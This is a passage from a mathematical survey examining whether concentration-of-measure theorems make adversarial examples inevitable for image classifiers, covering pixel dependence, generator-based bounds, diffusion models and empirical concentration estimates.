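with the same constants k₁ and k₂ for every n. With distances scaled so that typical points are about 1 apart, a classifier with a fixed error rate then has errors within order 1/√n of almost every input. For product measures, this means order √n changed values.

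The unit sphere, the unit cube and Gaussian vectors all form normal Lévy families, and so do random orderings of n items, where the distance between two orderings is the number of positions at which they differ. The positions in an ordering are not independent, because two items cannot occupy the same position. Independence is therefore sufficient for concentration but not necessary. Dependent pixels could produce a concentrated distribution if the dependence were weak enough.

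The published theorem mistakenly puts the logarithms for μ and γ under a single square root. Its proof gives the sum of two separate roots, as in the budget above. The single-root version is false for standard Gaussian vectors. It implies that whenever errors make up 1% of inputs, a step of 3.96 is enough for 99% of inputs to reach an error, but if the errors are all the inputs on one side of a flat cut, the step must be 4.65.

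Mahloujifar and colleagues also applied the product-measure result to training data, where independence is a standard assumption. Each coordinate is now a whole training example, and the attacker replaces some examples with other correctly labelled ones. Suppose a deterministic learning method produces a bad classifier from 1% of possible training sets of 50,000 images. By their formula, an attacker who knows the whole training set can raise that share to 99% by replacing about 680 images. The pixels within each image can depend on one another in any way, because the theorem requires only that the images be independent.

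### Where the proof uses independence

One way to prove a bound of this kind is to reveal the values of x one at a time and update the expected value of f after each. If the values are independent, revealing one gives no information about the later ones, so it can shift the expectation by at most 1. The n shifts partly cancel out, and f is typically within order √n of its average. If the values depend on one another, revealing one can shift the expectation by much more.

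In the extreme case, every pixel copies a single random bit. The only possible pictures are all black and all white, each with probability one half. Suppose a classifier is wrong only on the all-white picture. Its error rate is 50%, yet an attacker who starts from the all-black picture must change all n pixels to reach the error. The first pixel determines the whole picture, so revealing it changes the expected distance to the error from n/2 to either 0 or n.

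In a less extreme case, the image consists of independent blocks of m pixels, and all pixels in a block have the same value. There are n/m blocks, so McDiarmid's inequality gives a budget of order √(n/m) blocks. Changing a block means changing m pixels, so the budget in pixels is of order m·√(n/m) = √(nm). With μ = γ = 1%, it is 3.03√(nm).

For a picture with n = 150,528 values, blocks of m = 64 values raise the budget from 1,180 changes to about 9,400, or 6% of the picture. With fewer than ten blocks, the formula gives more changes than the picture has values, so it guarantees nothing. A better proof could not lower the budget below the order of √(nm), because some classifiers require that many changes. If each block is black or white at random and the classifier errs on the darkest 1% of pictures, an attacker needs about 2.33√(nm) changes to reach an error from 99% of pictures.

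### How pixels in photographs depend on one another

Researchers often describe the dependence between pixels with a picture's power spectrum. A Fourier transform breaks the picture into waves, and the spectrum gives the strength of the waves at each spatial frequency, the number of light-dark cycles across the picture. The pixels in random static are independent, so its spectrum is flat. In photographs, power falls roughly as 1/f², where f is the spatial frequency, so low frequencies are much stronger than high ones. *Multiscale relevance of natural images* divided a photograph of the Okavango Delta in Botswana into fifteen patches of 512 × 512 pixels, from smooth sky to tangled branches. At low frequencies, power fell as f^(−2.0 ± 0.1).

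The spectrum also determines the correlation between pixels at any distance. *Natural image statistics for mouse vision* calculates these correlations by applying an inverse Fourier transform to the spectrum. For an idealized 224 × 224 greyscale image that follows the 1/f² law exactly, this method gives a correlation of about 0.8 between neighbouring pixels. Each doubling of the distance lowers the correlation by about 0.13, so it is still about 0.2 for pixels 20 apart. Blur in a camera's optics weakens the highest frequencies, which makes neighbouring pixels even more alike.

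In the idealized picture, fewer than 1% of the waves carry half of the variance. Principal components show a similar imbalance across real images. *A Tour of Visualization Techniques for Computer Vision Datasets* (2022) analysed pictures of objects cropped and resized to 40 × 40 pixels, with 4,800 values each. The first component, which separated dark pictures from bright ones, accounted for about 24% of the variance. The first five together accounted for about 40%. If the values were independent and equally variable, each component would account for about 0.02%.

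Sources differ on how quickly variance falls from the largest components to the smallest. A 1/f² spectrum implies that the variance of the j-th largest component is roughly proportional to 1/j, while *Many Perception Tasks are Highly Redundant Functions of their Input Data* (2024) reports an exponential decline for CIFAR-10. In either case, images vary far more along a few directions than along the rest.

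Correlations between pixels are enough to rule out independence, but they measure only part of the dependence. *Two-Dimensional Hermite Filters Simplify the Description of High-Order Statistics of Natural Images* explains that lines, corners and edges appear in statistics that involve three or more pixels at once. Two pictures with the same spectrum can therefore look completely different.

### Inequalities for dependent values

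Concentration inequalities also exist for dependent values. In *Concentration Inequalities for Dependent Random Variables via the Martingale Method* (2008), Kontorovich and Ramanan proved one for sequences of values from a finite or countable set, which covers digital images whose pixels are read in a fixed order. They measured dependence by how strongly one value affects the probabilities of later values.

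Take two possible beginnings of a picture that agree on the first i − 1 values and differ at the i-th. For each later position j, compare the probabilities of everything that could happen from j to the end of the picture. The mixing coefficient η_ij is the largest difference in the probability of any such event, over all beginnings of this kind. It is 0 if the i-th value has no influence from position j onwards, and it can be as high as 1. For each i, add 1 to the sum of η_ij over all later positions, and let D be the largest result. The distance f to the error set then satisfies

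P(|f − a| ≥ t) ≤ 2·exp(−t²/(2nD²)).

Repeating the earlier derivation with μ = γ = 1% gives a budget of about 6.5·D·√n changed values. For independent values, D is 1 and the budget is about twice the one from McDiarmid's inequality. Kontorovich and Ramanan note that their constants are not the best possible. For images, the budget stays of order √n only if D remains below some fixed limit as n grows.

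Some dependent sequences easily meet this condition. In a Markov chain, each value depends on the past only through the value just before it. Let θ be the most that changing the current value can change the probability of any event involving the next value. If θ is the same at every step, D is at most 1/(1 − θ), which is 2 for θ = 0.5 and 100 for θ = 0.99. Smooth pictures have a θ close to 1. For example, if each pixel must be within 0.05 of the one before it, a black pixel and a white pixel can never have the same successor, so θ is exactly 1 and the formula gives no finite bound on D.

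Photographs also have a second dimension. If a square grey picture of n pixels is read row by row, the pixel directly below another comes √n positions later. Suppose that, for at least one choice of the earlier pixels, changing a pixel's value changes the probability of some event at the pixel below by η. The mixing coefficients for all the positions in between are then at least η, because that event is still to come. D is therefore at least 1 + η√n, and the budget is at least 6.5·η·n. Once η is more than about 0.15, the budget exceeds the number of pixels in the picture, whatever the resolution. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are so alike that η is almost certainly higher than this.

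This calculation shows only that one inequality is uninformative, and that inequality can be loose. For blocks of m copied pixels, D equals m and the inequality gives a budget of order m√n, which is larger than the √(nm) from the direct argument. A sharper inequality, or one designed for two-dimensional pictures, might give a tighter bound for some distributions.

But no inequality can prove a budget of order √n for photographs, because some sets of photographs are too far from the rest. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so changing k of a picture's n values alters its average brightness by at most k/n. Suppose that the brightest 1% of photographs have an average brightness above 0.7 and that half of all photographs are below 0.45. If a classifier is wrong exactly on the brightest 1%, an attacker who starts from any picture in the darker half must change at least a quarter of its values to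 cause an error. For a 224 × 224 colour picture, that is about 37,600 values, compared with 1,180 if the pixels were independent.

The brightness figures are illustrative, but the result does not depend on their exact values. A budget of order √n would require the differences in average brightness between photographs to shrink like 1/√n as resolution rises. Resizing a photograph hardly changes its average brightness, so these differences stay about the same. Photographs therefore do not form a normal Lévy family under ℓ0 distance. Adjusting every photograph to the same average brightness would not change this, because photographs also differ in other large-scale patterns, such as how much brighter the top half is than the bottom half.

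Concentration could still hold with a larger budget, such as a tenth of all values, but we could infer little about small attacks from a guarantee of that size. The example does not show that training could produce such an error set, and neither does Gilmer and colleagues' flat cut on MNIST.

### Gaussian data that vary more in some directions

Correlation has a similar effect on ℓ2 distance. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality that Ford and colleagues applied to noisy images assumes equal variation in every direction. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, extended it to Gaussian distributions that vary by different amounts in different directions. For ℓ2 distance and an error set E of probability μ, their inequality is

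P(ε-expansion of E) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε/σ_max),

where σ_max is the standard deviation in the direction of greatest variation, the first principal component.

The proof rescales the space so that the data vary equally in every direction and then applies the ordinary Gaussian inequality. Undoing the rescaling stretches distances by a factor of at most σ_max. A step of length ε/σ_max in the rescaled space therefore corresponds to a change of at most ε in the original space.

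Prescott and colleagues also showed that this bound is exact for ℓ2. If the error set is everything beyond a flat cut across the first principal component, it grows no faster than the inequality requires. Gilmer and colleagues had used such a cut in their MNIST experiment.

Suppose images have 3,072 values, as in CIFAR-10, and each value has a standard deviation of 0.25. The total variance is then 3,072 × 0.25², or 192. If the values are independent Gaussians, σ_max is 0.25. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 is therefore two standard deviations, and a 5% error set must grow to at least Φ(−1.645 + 2), or about 64%.

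Suppose correlations put 29% of the variance in the first principal component, as they would if every pair of values had a correlation of 0.29. The variance in that direction is then 55.7, so the standard deviation, σ_max, is 7.46. The same budget is only 0.067 of these standard deviations, so a 5% error set is only guaranteed to grow to at least 5.7%.

| Share of variance in the first component | σ_max | Least growth of a 5% error set at ε = 0.5 | Distance that guarantees growth to 50% |
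|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03% (independent values) | 0.25 | to 64% | 0.41 |
| 1% | 1.39 | to 10% | 2.3 |
| 10% | 4.38 | to 6.3% | 7.2 |
| 24% | 6.79 | to 5.8% | 11.2 |
| 29% | 7.46 | to 5.7% | 12.3 |

The standard deviation of 0.25 and the shares are illustrative, except for the 24% measured in the object crops. The total pixel variance is the same in every row. The exact share makes little difference once it is above a few per cent. Even a 1% share lowers the guarantee at the usual budget from 64% to 10%.

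Copied pixels have the same effect here as they did on the ℓ0 budget. Blocks of m identical values multiply σ_max by √m, so the attacker needs a change √m times as long for the same guarantee. If the first principal component keeps a fixed share of the variance as n grows, σ_max and the diameter of the cube both grow like √n, so the distance in the guarantee no longer becomes small compared with the diameter.

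Photographs are not Gaussian (their pixel values cannot go below 0 or above 1, for example), so the table does not describe them exactly. But researchers can make a flat cut across the direction of greatest variation in any dataset. How much the set beyond the cut grows then depends on how many images lie just short of the cut, which researchers can count directly. Prescott and colleagues went on to search image datasets for cuts with few images nearby.

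For ℓ∞ distance, the guarantee is weak even when pixel values are independent, because the slowest-growing error set is defined by a threshold on a single pixel value. With a standard deviation of 0.25 and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the inequality guarantees only that an error set covering 5% of inputs grows to 6.4%, however many other pixel values the attacker can change. Correlation cannot strengthen this guarantee, because the quantity that replaces σ_max for ℓ∞ is never below the standard deviation of the most variable pixel.

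A trained classifier's errors may be much closer to typical pictures than these inequalities guarantee. In the same Gaussian model, suppose the classifier is wrong on the 5% of pictures that lie farthest along a direction in which the standard deviation is only 0.05. An ℓ2 change of 0.5 is ten standard deviations in that direction, enough to move practically every picture into the error set.

Networks can learn from such directions. In CIFAR-10 experiments from *Many Perception Tasks are Highly Redundant Functions of their Input Data*, networks trained only on components too faint for people to see still reached non-trivial accuracy. If an ordinary network also relies on these components, small changes to them could alter its classification, even though the distribution of the images does not make this inevitable.

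## Images modelled as smooth functions of Gaussian noise

An image generator is usually a neural network that turns a list of d random numbers, the latent vector z, into a picture g(z). The numbers are typically independent standard normal values, and d is often about 100. Fawzi and colleagues assumed that photographs arise in this way, with a smooth g. Their assumption allows neighbouring pixels to be alike and puts no limit on density. The pictures may even lie on a curved surface with no volume, where the cube theorem guarantees nothing. The strength of their result depends instead on how smooth g is.

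### The theorem and its proof

A function ω, called the modulus of continuity, describes how smooth g is. If two latent vectors are a distance t apart, g maps them to images at most ω(t) apart. The simplest case is a Lipschitz generator, which stretches distances by at most a fixed factor L, so ω(t) = Lt.

The proof applies the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality to latent vectors. If a set of latent vectors has probability Φ(a), the inequality implies that the vectors within distance t of the set have probability at least Φ(a + t).

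Take any classifier and one of its labels, i, and let Φ(aᵢ) be the probability that a random picture gets a label other than i. The latent vectors of those pictures form a set whose t-expansion has probability at least Φ(aᵢ + t). Removing the original set leaves at least Φ(aᵢ + t) − Φ(aᵢ). Every latent vector that remains gives a picture labelled i, but a step of at most t leads to a picture with a different label. That step changes the picture by at most ω(t), so a picture change of ε allows t = ω⁻¹(ε). Adding up the K labels gives

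P(some change of at most ε alters the label) ≥ Σᵢ [Φ(aᵢ + ω⁻¹(ε)) − Φ(aᵢ)].

For a Lipschitz generator, ω⁻¹(ε) is ε/L. The table gives the guaranteed share of vulnerable pictures when all labels are equally common.

| Change ε | 2 labels | 10 labels | 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 L | 8% | 16% | 29% |
| 0.5 L | 38% | 63% | 83% |
| L | 68% | 89% | 98% |
| 2 L | 95% | 99.5% | over 99.9% |

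No better general bound is possible for two labels, because the vulnerable share is exactly the one in the table when g preserves distances and the classifier's boundary is flat in latent space. Other boundaries can leave far more pictures vulnerable. Fawzi and colleagues describe a classifier that divides latent space into unit cubes and labels them like a chessboard. With d = 100 and L = 1, a change of 0.05 can alter the label of at least 99.4% of pictures, compared with 4% for a flat boundary.

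They also proved that different classifiers share adversarial examples. Suppose two classifiers disagree on at most 1% of pictures, and the first assigns each label to at most 49% of them. Then, for at least 81% of pictures, some single change of length at most 2L alters both classifiers' answers.

### How small L can be

Whether 2L is a small change depends on the norm of the images. Fawzi and colleagues rescale them so that a typical image has a norm of about √d, like a typical latent vector. If L stays fixed while d grows, 2L becomes negligible compared with that norm.

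For photographs, L can't stay fixed on this scale. By the Gaussian Poincaré inequality, any L-Lipschitz function of a standard Gaussian vector has variance at most L². A picture's position along the first principal component is an L-Lipschitz function of the noise, so its standard deviation is at most L. If the first component holds 24% of the variance, as in the object crops described earlier, L is at least 35% of the typical distance between two random pictures, however large d is.

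In this model, a smooth function g turns Gaussian noise into pictures, and L is the most that g can stretch distances. When g is linear, the pictures are Gaussian with unequal variances, and L equals their standard deviation in the direction where they vary most. A curved g that produces the same variances needs an L at least as large. For pictures of CIFAR-10's size whose values have a standard deviation of 0.25, this makes L at least 6.8. With ten equally common labels, the share of pictures that the theorem proves vulnerable to an ℓ2 change of 0.5 is then at most 12%.

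### Changes that leave the distribution

The proof shows that adversarial examples exist among the images the generator can produce. Real attackers can use any image, so they may need a smaller change. Fawzi and colleagues showed that, for a suitable classifier, allowing any image reduces the necessary change by at most half.

Given any classifier f, they define a new one that finds the generated picture nearest to its input and returns f's label for that picture. Suppose an attacker changes the new classifier's answer by moving a generated picture x to x′. Let y be the generated picture nearest to x′. Since x is also generated, y is no farther from x′ than x is, so the distance from x to y is at most twice the distance from x to x′. The attack succeeded, so f gives x and y different labels. If f gives the same label to every generated picture within r of x, no change to x shorter than r/2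 can alter the new classifier's answer. Tramèr's conversion of detectors into classifiers uses a similar search and loses the same factor of two.

A further theorem allows the generator to be imperfect. It measures the imperfection by the Wasserstein distance δ, the smallest average distance between partners when generated pictures are paired with real ones. If the labels are equally common and the generator has Lipschitz constant L, the average distance from a real picture to the nearest change of label is at most 0.80L + δ for two labels, 0.47L + δ for ten and 0.28L + δ for 1,000.

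The bound is below 0.5 on CIFAR-10 only if δ is also below 0.5. Spread evenly over a picture's 3,072 values, a δ of 0.5 is a difference of about 2.3 grey levels per value between a generated picture and its real partner. This is a strict requirement, because generated pictures can look convincing without being nearly that close to real ones.

### The bounds for house numbers and CIFAR-10

Fawzi and colleagues computed their bound for two generators with d = 100, one trained on SVHN house numbers and one on CIFAR-10. Both were DCGANs, an early kind of generative adversarial network (GAN), in which the generator is trained against a second network that tries to tell generated pictures from real ones. They estimated ω by searching near each of 100 random latent vectors for the largest change in the picture.

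The table gives the distance within which 25% of pictures can be made to change label, divided by the average norm of the pictures or latent vectors. Each range covers three networks. One of the CIFAR-10 networks had adversarial training.

| Dataset and kind of change | Greatest distance the theorem allows | Distance found for the networks |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, in latent space | 0.016 | 0.0061–0.0066 |
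| SVHN, generated pictures only | 0.36 | 0.031–0.033 |
| SVHN, any picture | 0.36 | 0.0039–0.014 |
| CIFAR-10, in latent space | 0.016 | 0.0025–0.0036 |
| CIFAR-10, generated pictures only | 0.10 | 0.0048–0.0083 |
| CIFAR-10, any picture | 0.10 | 0.00020–0.0020 |

In latent space, the networks' distances to adversarial examples are between a sixth and two fifths of the greatest possible distance, so the isoperimetric inequality describes them fairly well. In picture space, the bound is at least ten times the actual distance for every network. The smoothness estimate probably explains much of this difference, because ω describes the steepest directions and g may be much flatter in most others. The search for the steepest directions can also miss them, and the true bound is then even weaker.

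On CIFAR-10, a tenth of the average norm is more than twice the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5, whether pixel values run from 0 to 1 or from −1 to 1. The bound therefore does not rule out a classifier that withstands attacks within that budget on every generated picture. It also omits δ, so it applies to the generator's pictures and not to the photographs in CIFAR-10.

### Replacing the Gaussian with a transport inequality

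Dohmatob (2018), in *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness*, proved a theorem that does not require a generator. It concerns imperfect classifiers and treats each class separately. The distribution μ of a class must satisfy Talagrand's transport inequality,

W₂(ν, μ) ≤ σ√(2·KL(ν‖μ)) for every distribution ν.

Here W₂ is the smallest root-mean-square distance that probability can travel when μ is rearranged into ν. KL, the relative entropy, measures how much ν's probabilities differ from μ's. The inequality means that a moderate change in probabilities never requires moving probability very far. The constant σ, which Dohmatob calls the natural noise level, sets the scale of that distance.

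An argument by Katalin Marton turns this into a statement about errors. Let the error set have probability p, and let q be the probability of the points farther than ε from it. Restricting μ to the error set gives a distribution with relative entropy ln(1/p), so its transport distance from μ is at most σ√(2 ln(1/p)). The same holds for the distant points with q in place of p. Moving one restricted distribution onto the other takes at least ε, so by the triangle inequality

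ε ≤ σ√(2 ln(1/p)) + σ√(2 ln(1/q)).

With p = q = 1%, the right-hand side is 6.1σ, so at least 99% of the class lies within 6.1σ of an error. The exact figure for a Gaussian is 4.65σ, so the more general theorem's bound is only a little looser.

Several families of distributions satisfy the inequality:

- Gaussian distributions, where σ is the standard deviation in the direction of greatest variation, and densities whose logarithm curves downwards at least as sharply as a Gaussian's in every direction;
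- the uniform distribution on a sphere of radius r in n dimensions, where σ is about r/√n;
- the output of a Lipschitz generator whose input satisfies the inequality, where σ is L times the input's value.

The second family gives essentially the result of Gilmer and colleagues, and the third covers both Fawzi and colleagues' generators and the uniform cube. Dohmatob also allows the density to differ from a suitable one by a factor that varies at most R-fold, in which case the theorem holds with σ multiplied by R. This helps little with images, because a factor that changes by 1% for each of 3,072 values can vary 10¹³-fold overall. A class of two separate clusters doesn't satisfy the inequality for any σ.

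Nobody has shown that a class of photographs satisfies the inequality with a useful σ. Dohmatob attacked a network that was 98% accurate on MNIST and found that its accuracy fell slowly at first and then very fast as the allowed ℓ∞ perturbation grew. He took this as a sign that the theorem might apply to real data, but said that firmer evidence would need more experiments. The curve describes only one network, and a vulnerable network can produce such a curve even on data where a robust classifier exists.

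Gilmer and colleagues divided MNIST with a flat cut that gives 1% error at an average distance of 6.59. Dohmatob's theorem limits this average to 4.29σ, so MNIST as a whole can satisfy the bound only if σ is at least 1.54. With σ that large, the theorem guarantees nothing for a 1% error rate until ε exceeds 4.7, which is more than three times the distance to an ordinary network's errors.

The paper also has a corollary for ℓ∞ attacks that divides all these distances by √n. This corollary is false in general, because an error set defined by a threshold on a single value, as in the earlier ℓ∞ examples, does not get any closer as n grows.

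### Smoothness and the gap between classes

A smooth function of one Gaussian vector can't produce two large classes with a wide, almost empty gap between them. Suppose that each of two classes contains 49.5% of pictures, that the classes are at least s apart, and that the remaining 1% of pictures lie between them. If the function g that maps latent vectors to pictures is Lipschitz with constant L, the latent vectors of the two classes are at least s/L apart.

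Expand the first class's set of latent vectors by any distance below s/L. The expanded set still contains none of the second class, so its probability is at most 50.5%. By the isoperimetric inequality, this requires

Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.495) + s/L) ≤ 0.505,

so s/L is at most 2Φ⁻¹(0.505), or 0.025. L must therefore be at least about 40s.

| Share of pictures between the classes | Smallest possible L |
|---|---|
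| 10% | 4 s |
| 1% | 40 s |
| 0.1% | 400 s |

A classifier with its boundary in the middle of the gap withstands any change shorter than s/2 on both classes. This is consistent with the theorem of Fawzi and colleagues, which guarantees vulnerability for only 1% of pictures at L = 40s and ε = s/2, the share that lies between the classes.

Fawzi and colleagues allow ω(0) to be positive, which lets g jump from one class to another. But ω⁻¹(ε) is then undefined for any ε smaller than the jump, so the theorem gives no guarantee for changes that small. If two classes are exactly s apart, a jump between them has a length of at least s, while no classifier can be robust on both to changes larger than s/2.

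Measurements on trained generators are consistent with this. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models*, estimated a local L of 27 for a GAN trained on all ten MNIST digits together. For a GAN that also took the digit as input, the estimates for single digits were much lower, such as 7.9 for zeros and 10.3 for fours. The two GANs had different designs, so the gaps between digits may not explain the whole difference. If 27 were a true Lipschitz constant, any gap of width 1 between two equal halves of the first GAN's output would contain at least 1.5% of its images.

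Zhang and colleagues put L = 27 into a simplified version of Fawzi and colleagues' bound and found that it guaranteed nothing for changes below 3. The full formula gives a stronger result, guaranteeing that 18% of pictures are vulnerable at ε = 3 when there are ten equally common digits.

The pictures in the gap also make the theorem harder to interpret. A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Fawzi and colleagues objected that the theorem requires every generated picture to have a class. In a generator of faces, a latent vector halfway between those of two real people gives a plausible face that belongs to neither. A small change can push that face across the classifier's boundary, but the boundary there is arbitrary, and the person may not exist. The reviewer suspected that such in-between pictures make up much of the vulnerable share, and that real training data may consist of separate clusters.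 If so, the theorem does not explain why networks fail on clear photographs.

The theorem still applies if in-between pictures get their own label, such as "none of these", because a change to that label also counts. But changing a clear face's label to "none of these" may do less harm than making the classifier mistake one person for another.

### A separate generator for each class

A conditional generator avoids producing images that fall between classes. It first draws a class at random and then applies that class's own function gᵢ. Each gᵢ can be smooth however far apart the classes are. Fawzi and colleagues suggested treating such a model as a single non-smooth generator.

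No boundary now has to cut through the generated pictures. A classifier that labels every output of gᵢ as class i makes no mistakes, and isoperimetry does not place any other label near those pictures. What remains is a statement about errors inside a class. Zhang and colleagues proved that, if class i has frequency pᵢ, error rate μᵢ and local Lipschitz constant Lᵢ, the share of pictures within ε of an error is at least

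Σᵢ pᵢ · Φ(Φ⁻¹(μᵢ) + ε/Lᵢ),

minus a small allowance for latent vectors around which the generator is steeper than Lᵢ. A class without errors contributes nothing to the sum. With an error rate of 5% in every class and ε equal to L, at least 26% of pictures are near an error.

The researchers tested this on two sets of generated images. One contained MNIST-like digits. The other, ImageNet10, contained images of ten ImageNet classes, generated by BigGAN, a large conditional GAN, and reduced to 32 × 32 pixels. They trained classifiers on these images with several defences, then attacked the classifiers with PGD. The limits in the table assume an error rate of at least 1.5% in every digit class and 15% in every ImageNet10 class, close to the defended networks' lowest error rates on unattacked images.

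| Pictures | ℓ2 change | Theoretical limit on accuracy under attack | Best trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated digits | 1 | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Generated digits | 2 | 97.8% | 83.5% |
| Generated digits | 3 | 97.2% | 58.9% |
| ImageNet10 | 1 | 83.5% | 68.5% |
| ImageNet10 | 2 | 81.8% | 49.1% |
| ImageNet10 | 3 | 80.0% | 27.8% |

For ImageNet10, a change of size ε = 3 lowers the limit only from 85% to 80%, while the best network's accuracy falls from 83% to 28%. So the theorem explains little of these networks' vulnerability. It would explain even less for classifiers whose errors fall mostly in one or two classes. If a classifier mislabelled all of one of the ten classes and half of another, its overall error rate would still be 15%, but the limit at ε = 3 would be about 84%.

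The estimates of Lᵢ are probably too low. For each of 1,000 latent vectors, Zhang and colleagues tried 2,000 random neighbours and recorded the greatest stretching, but random steps in more than 100 dimensions rarely point in the steepest direction. For a linear generator with a slope of 10 in one direction and 1 in 119 others, this procedure would give an estimate below 5, when the correct value is 10. Correcting the estimates would raise the limits further, so the comparison with trained networks would still hold.

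A high limit does not show that any classifier can reach it, so Zhang and colleagues looked for adversarial examples among the generator's own pictures. They found far fewer than with PGD, especially on ImageNet10, where accuracy against these restricted attacks came close to the limit. This matters because, under the error-region definition, a hypothetical second classifier could make the same mistakes on generated pictures and none elsewhere. It would be as robust against all attacks as the first is against attacks restricted to generated pictures.

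However, the attack may have missed some nearby errors. It had to find a latent vector whose picture was both misclassified and close to the original, and this search was difficult and could fail from a poor starting point. Zhang and colleagues concluded that inevitability results such as Fawzi and colleagues' "do not apply to real image distributions". Their experiments support the narrower claim that, for two sets of generated pictures, smoothness within each class does not force the networks they trained to be vulnerable.

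### Concentration in the output of diffusion models

Diffusion models have since replaced GANs as the standard image generators. They start from pure noise and use a trained network to remove it in many small steps. *Gaussian Universality for Diffusion Models* (Ghane, Bao and colleagues, 2025) gave conditions under which the images they generate for each class are concentrated.

The main condition is that each sampling step is Lipschitz with a factor of at most 1, meaning that it never increases the distance between two inputs. The whole process then has the same property, however many steps it takes. The starting noise is Gaussian and therefore concentrated, so the output is concentrated too. Each step may violate the condition with a probability that falls exponentially with the number of dimensions.

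Ghane and colleagues assume this condition but say they could not prove it. Many parts of the denoising network are Lipschitz, but their constants can exceed 1, and self-attention layers are not Lipschitz over all possible inputs. As partial evidence, they tracked 10,240 images through a 256-step sampler and found that the norm fell at each step. They also report that two independent starting points end up much closer together than they began.

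Neither observation shows that the condition holds. For example, a map could replace every noise vector with one of two fixed pictures of small norm, depending on the sign of the vector's first entry. This would reduce the norm of almost every vector and bring most pairs closer together. But two nearly identical vectors whose first entries have opposite signs would become different pictures, so the map isn't continuous. A diffusion model that separates distinct kinds of picture within a class could behave similarly near the boundary between them.

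The stated bound also seems to omit the size of the starting noise. For any function whose value changes by at most the distance between two pictures, Ghane and colleagues give the probability of a deviation greater than s from the average as at most 2·exp(−s²/2), plus a negligible term. But the sampler in their experiments starts from noise with a standard deviation of 80. If we know only that the sampler's steps do not increase distances, the bound should be 2·exp(−s²/(2·80²)). This is below 1 only when s exceeds 94, which is 42% of the diameter of the space of 64 × 64 colour pictures with values from −1 to 1. The bound would be better if the steps shrank all distances strongly, but the theorem does not assume this.

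The generated images rule out very strong concentration. Within each class, Ghane and colleagues found that the variance of the i-th principal component falls roughly as a power of i, between 1/i and 1/i^1.4. If this law held for all 12,288 components, the first would contain between 10% and 33% of the variance. If pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1, have a standard deviation of 0.25 within a class, even a 10% share gives the first component a standard deviation of 8.8. A Lipschitz generator of such a class must therefore have L of at least 8.8. At L = 8.8, if 5% of the class is misclassified, the isoperimetric inequality guarantees only that at least 5.6% is misclassified or within an ℓ2 distance of 0.5 of an error.

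Ghane and colleagues report that Edric Tam and David Dunson proved a similar concentration result at about the same time. The result covers every generator built from Lipschitz operations, and Tam and Dunson explored it mainly for GANs.

### Generated pictures as substitutes for photographs

All of these results apply to photographs only if generated pictures are close enough substitutes, which they are for some purposes. Ghane and colleagues used a pretrained network to extract features from generated pictures of churches, tench, springer spaniels and French horns. A simple classifier trained on the leading components of those features was almost perfectly accurate on real photographs of the same four classes.

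Other comparisons show a difference between generated and real images. Researchers have compared the test errors of linear classifiers trained on images with those of the same classifiers trained on Gaussian data with the same means and covariances. According to Ghane and colleagues' review of this work, the errors matched for GAN images but not for real CIFAR-10 images. In their own experiments on 20 ImageNet classes, the errors also matched for diffusion images. Generated images may therefore resemble Gaussian data in ways that photographs do not. Even a match would be little evidence about robustness, because it concerns the average error of linear classifiers, not the distance from an image to the nearest one that an arbitrary classifier gets wrong.

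Substituting generated pictures for real photographs is a particular problem for inevitability theorems, because the output of a Lipschitz function of Gaussian noise is concentrated by construction, whatever data the function was trained on. If real photographs formed separate clusters, a smooth generator trained on them would still have to put some pictures in the gaps or leave out some clusters. A person looking at a few hundred samples could easily miss either fault if it affected 1% of pictures, but reducing the share of pictures in a gap from 1% to 0.1% requires a Lipschitz constant L ten times as large.

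## Concentration measured on image datasets

Researchers can avoid relying on generated pictures by estimating concentration from the photographs themselves. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, proposed a general way to do this that assumes no formula for the distribution. It needs only a sample of images, an error rate p and a distance ε. The quantity to estimate is

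h(p, ε) = inf { μ(ε-expansion of E) : μ(E) ≥ p },

the smallest share of images that can lie within ε of an error set of probability at least p. When p is ½, 1 − h is the concentration function.

A classifier's adversarial risk is the share of inputs that lie within ε of an error, including the errors themselves. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* proves that every classifier with an error rate of at least p has an adversarial risk of at least h(p, ε). If h(0.05, 8/255) were close to 1 for photographs, any classifier with 5% error would be vulnerable on nearly all of them. A value close to 0.05 would mean that a 5% error rate forces almost no vulnerability beyond the errors themselves.

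### Why the search needs a limited family of sets

Nobody knows the true probability of a set of photographs, so the method estimates it by the share of sampled images that fall in the set. It then searches for a set that contains at least a share p of the sample and whose ε-expansion contains as little of the sample as possible.

A search over all possible sets would give a meaningless answer, because it could choose any 5% of the sampled images as the error set. If hardly any other sampled image lay within ε of those isolated points, the estimated adversarial risk would be about 5%, whatever the distribution. Random points on the 3,072-dimensional sphere are about 1.4 apart, so the estimate would be about 5% there too, even though error sets on the sphere actually grow very fast.

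The search must therefore use a family of sets simple enough for the sample to represent. Suppose that, for every set in the family and its ε-expansion, the share of sampled images is within δ of the true probability. Let h_G be the true minimum over sets in the family. The minimum on the sample then lies between h_G(p − δ, ε) − δ and h_G(p + δ, ε) + δ.

The condition on expansions rules out many families, because a simple set can have a complicated expansion. Mahloujifar and colleagues did not define sets with decision trees or neural networks in their main experiments, because nobody had shown that the expansions of such sets meet the condition. When they tried sets defined by a neural network, the results were much worse on new images than on the images used for the search.

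They chose boxes for ℓ∞ distance and balls for ℓ2 distance. Expanding a ball by ε in ℓ2 gives a larger ball. They proved that, under mild conditions on the distribution, the minimum over the family with T boxes or balls and at least T⁴ sampled images converges to the true h(p, ε) as T grows. The theorem does not give the error for any one sample, and it assumes that the search finds the best set in the family.

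### Boxes and balls

Finding the best arrangement of boxes exactly is too hard, so the researchers used a clustering shortcut. An error set that contains part of a dense cluster of images quickly grows to cover the rest, so a slow-growing set should avoid such clusters. They ranked the images by distance to their 50th nearest neighbour, grouped the most tightly packed ones into T clusters and drew a box around each, with everything outside the boxes as the error set. They adjusted how many images to cluster until the error set held the required share.

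For ℓ2, the error set is the union of T balls centred on training images. The algorithm places the balls one at a time, putting each where it adds the fewest images to the expansion.

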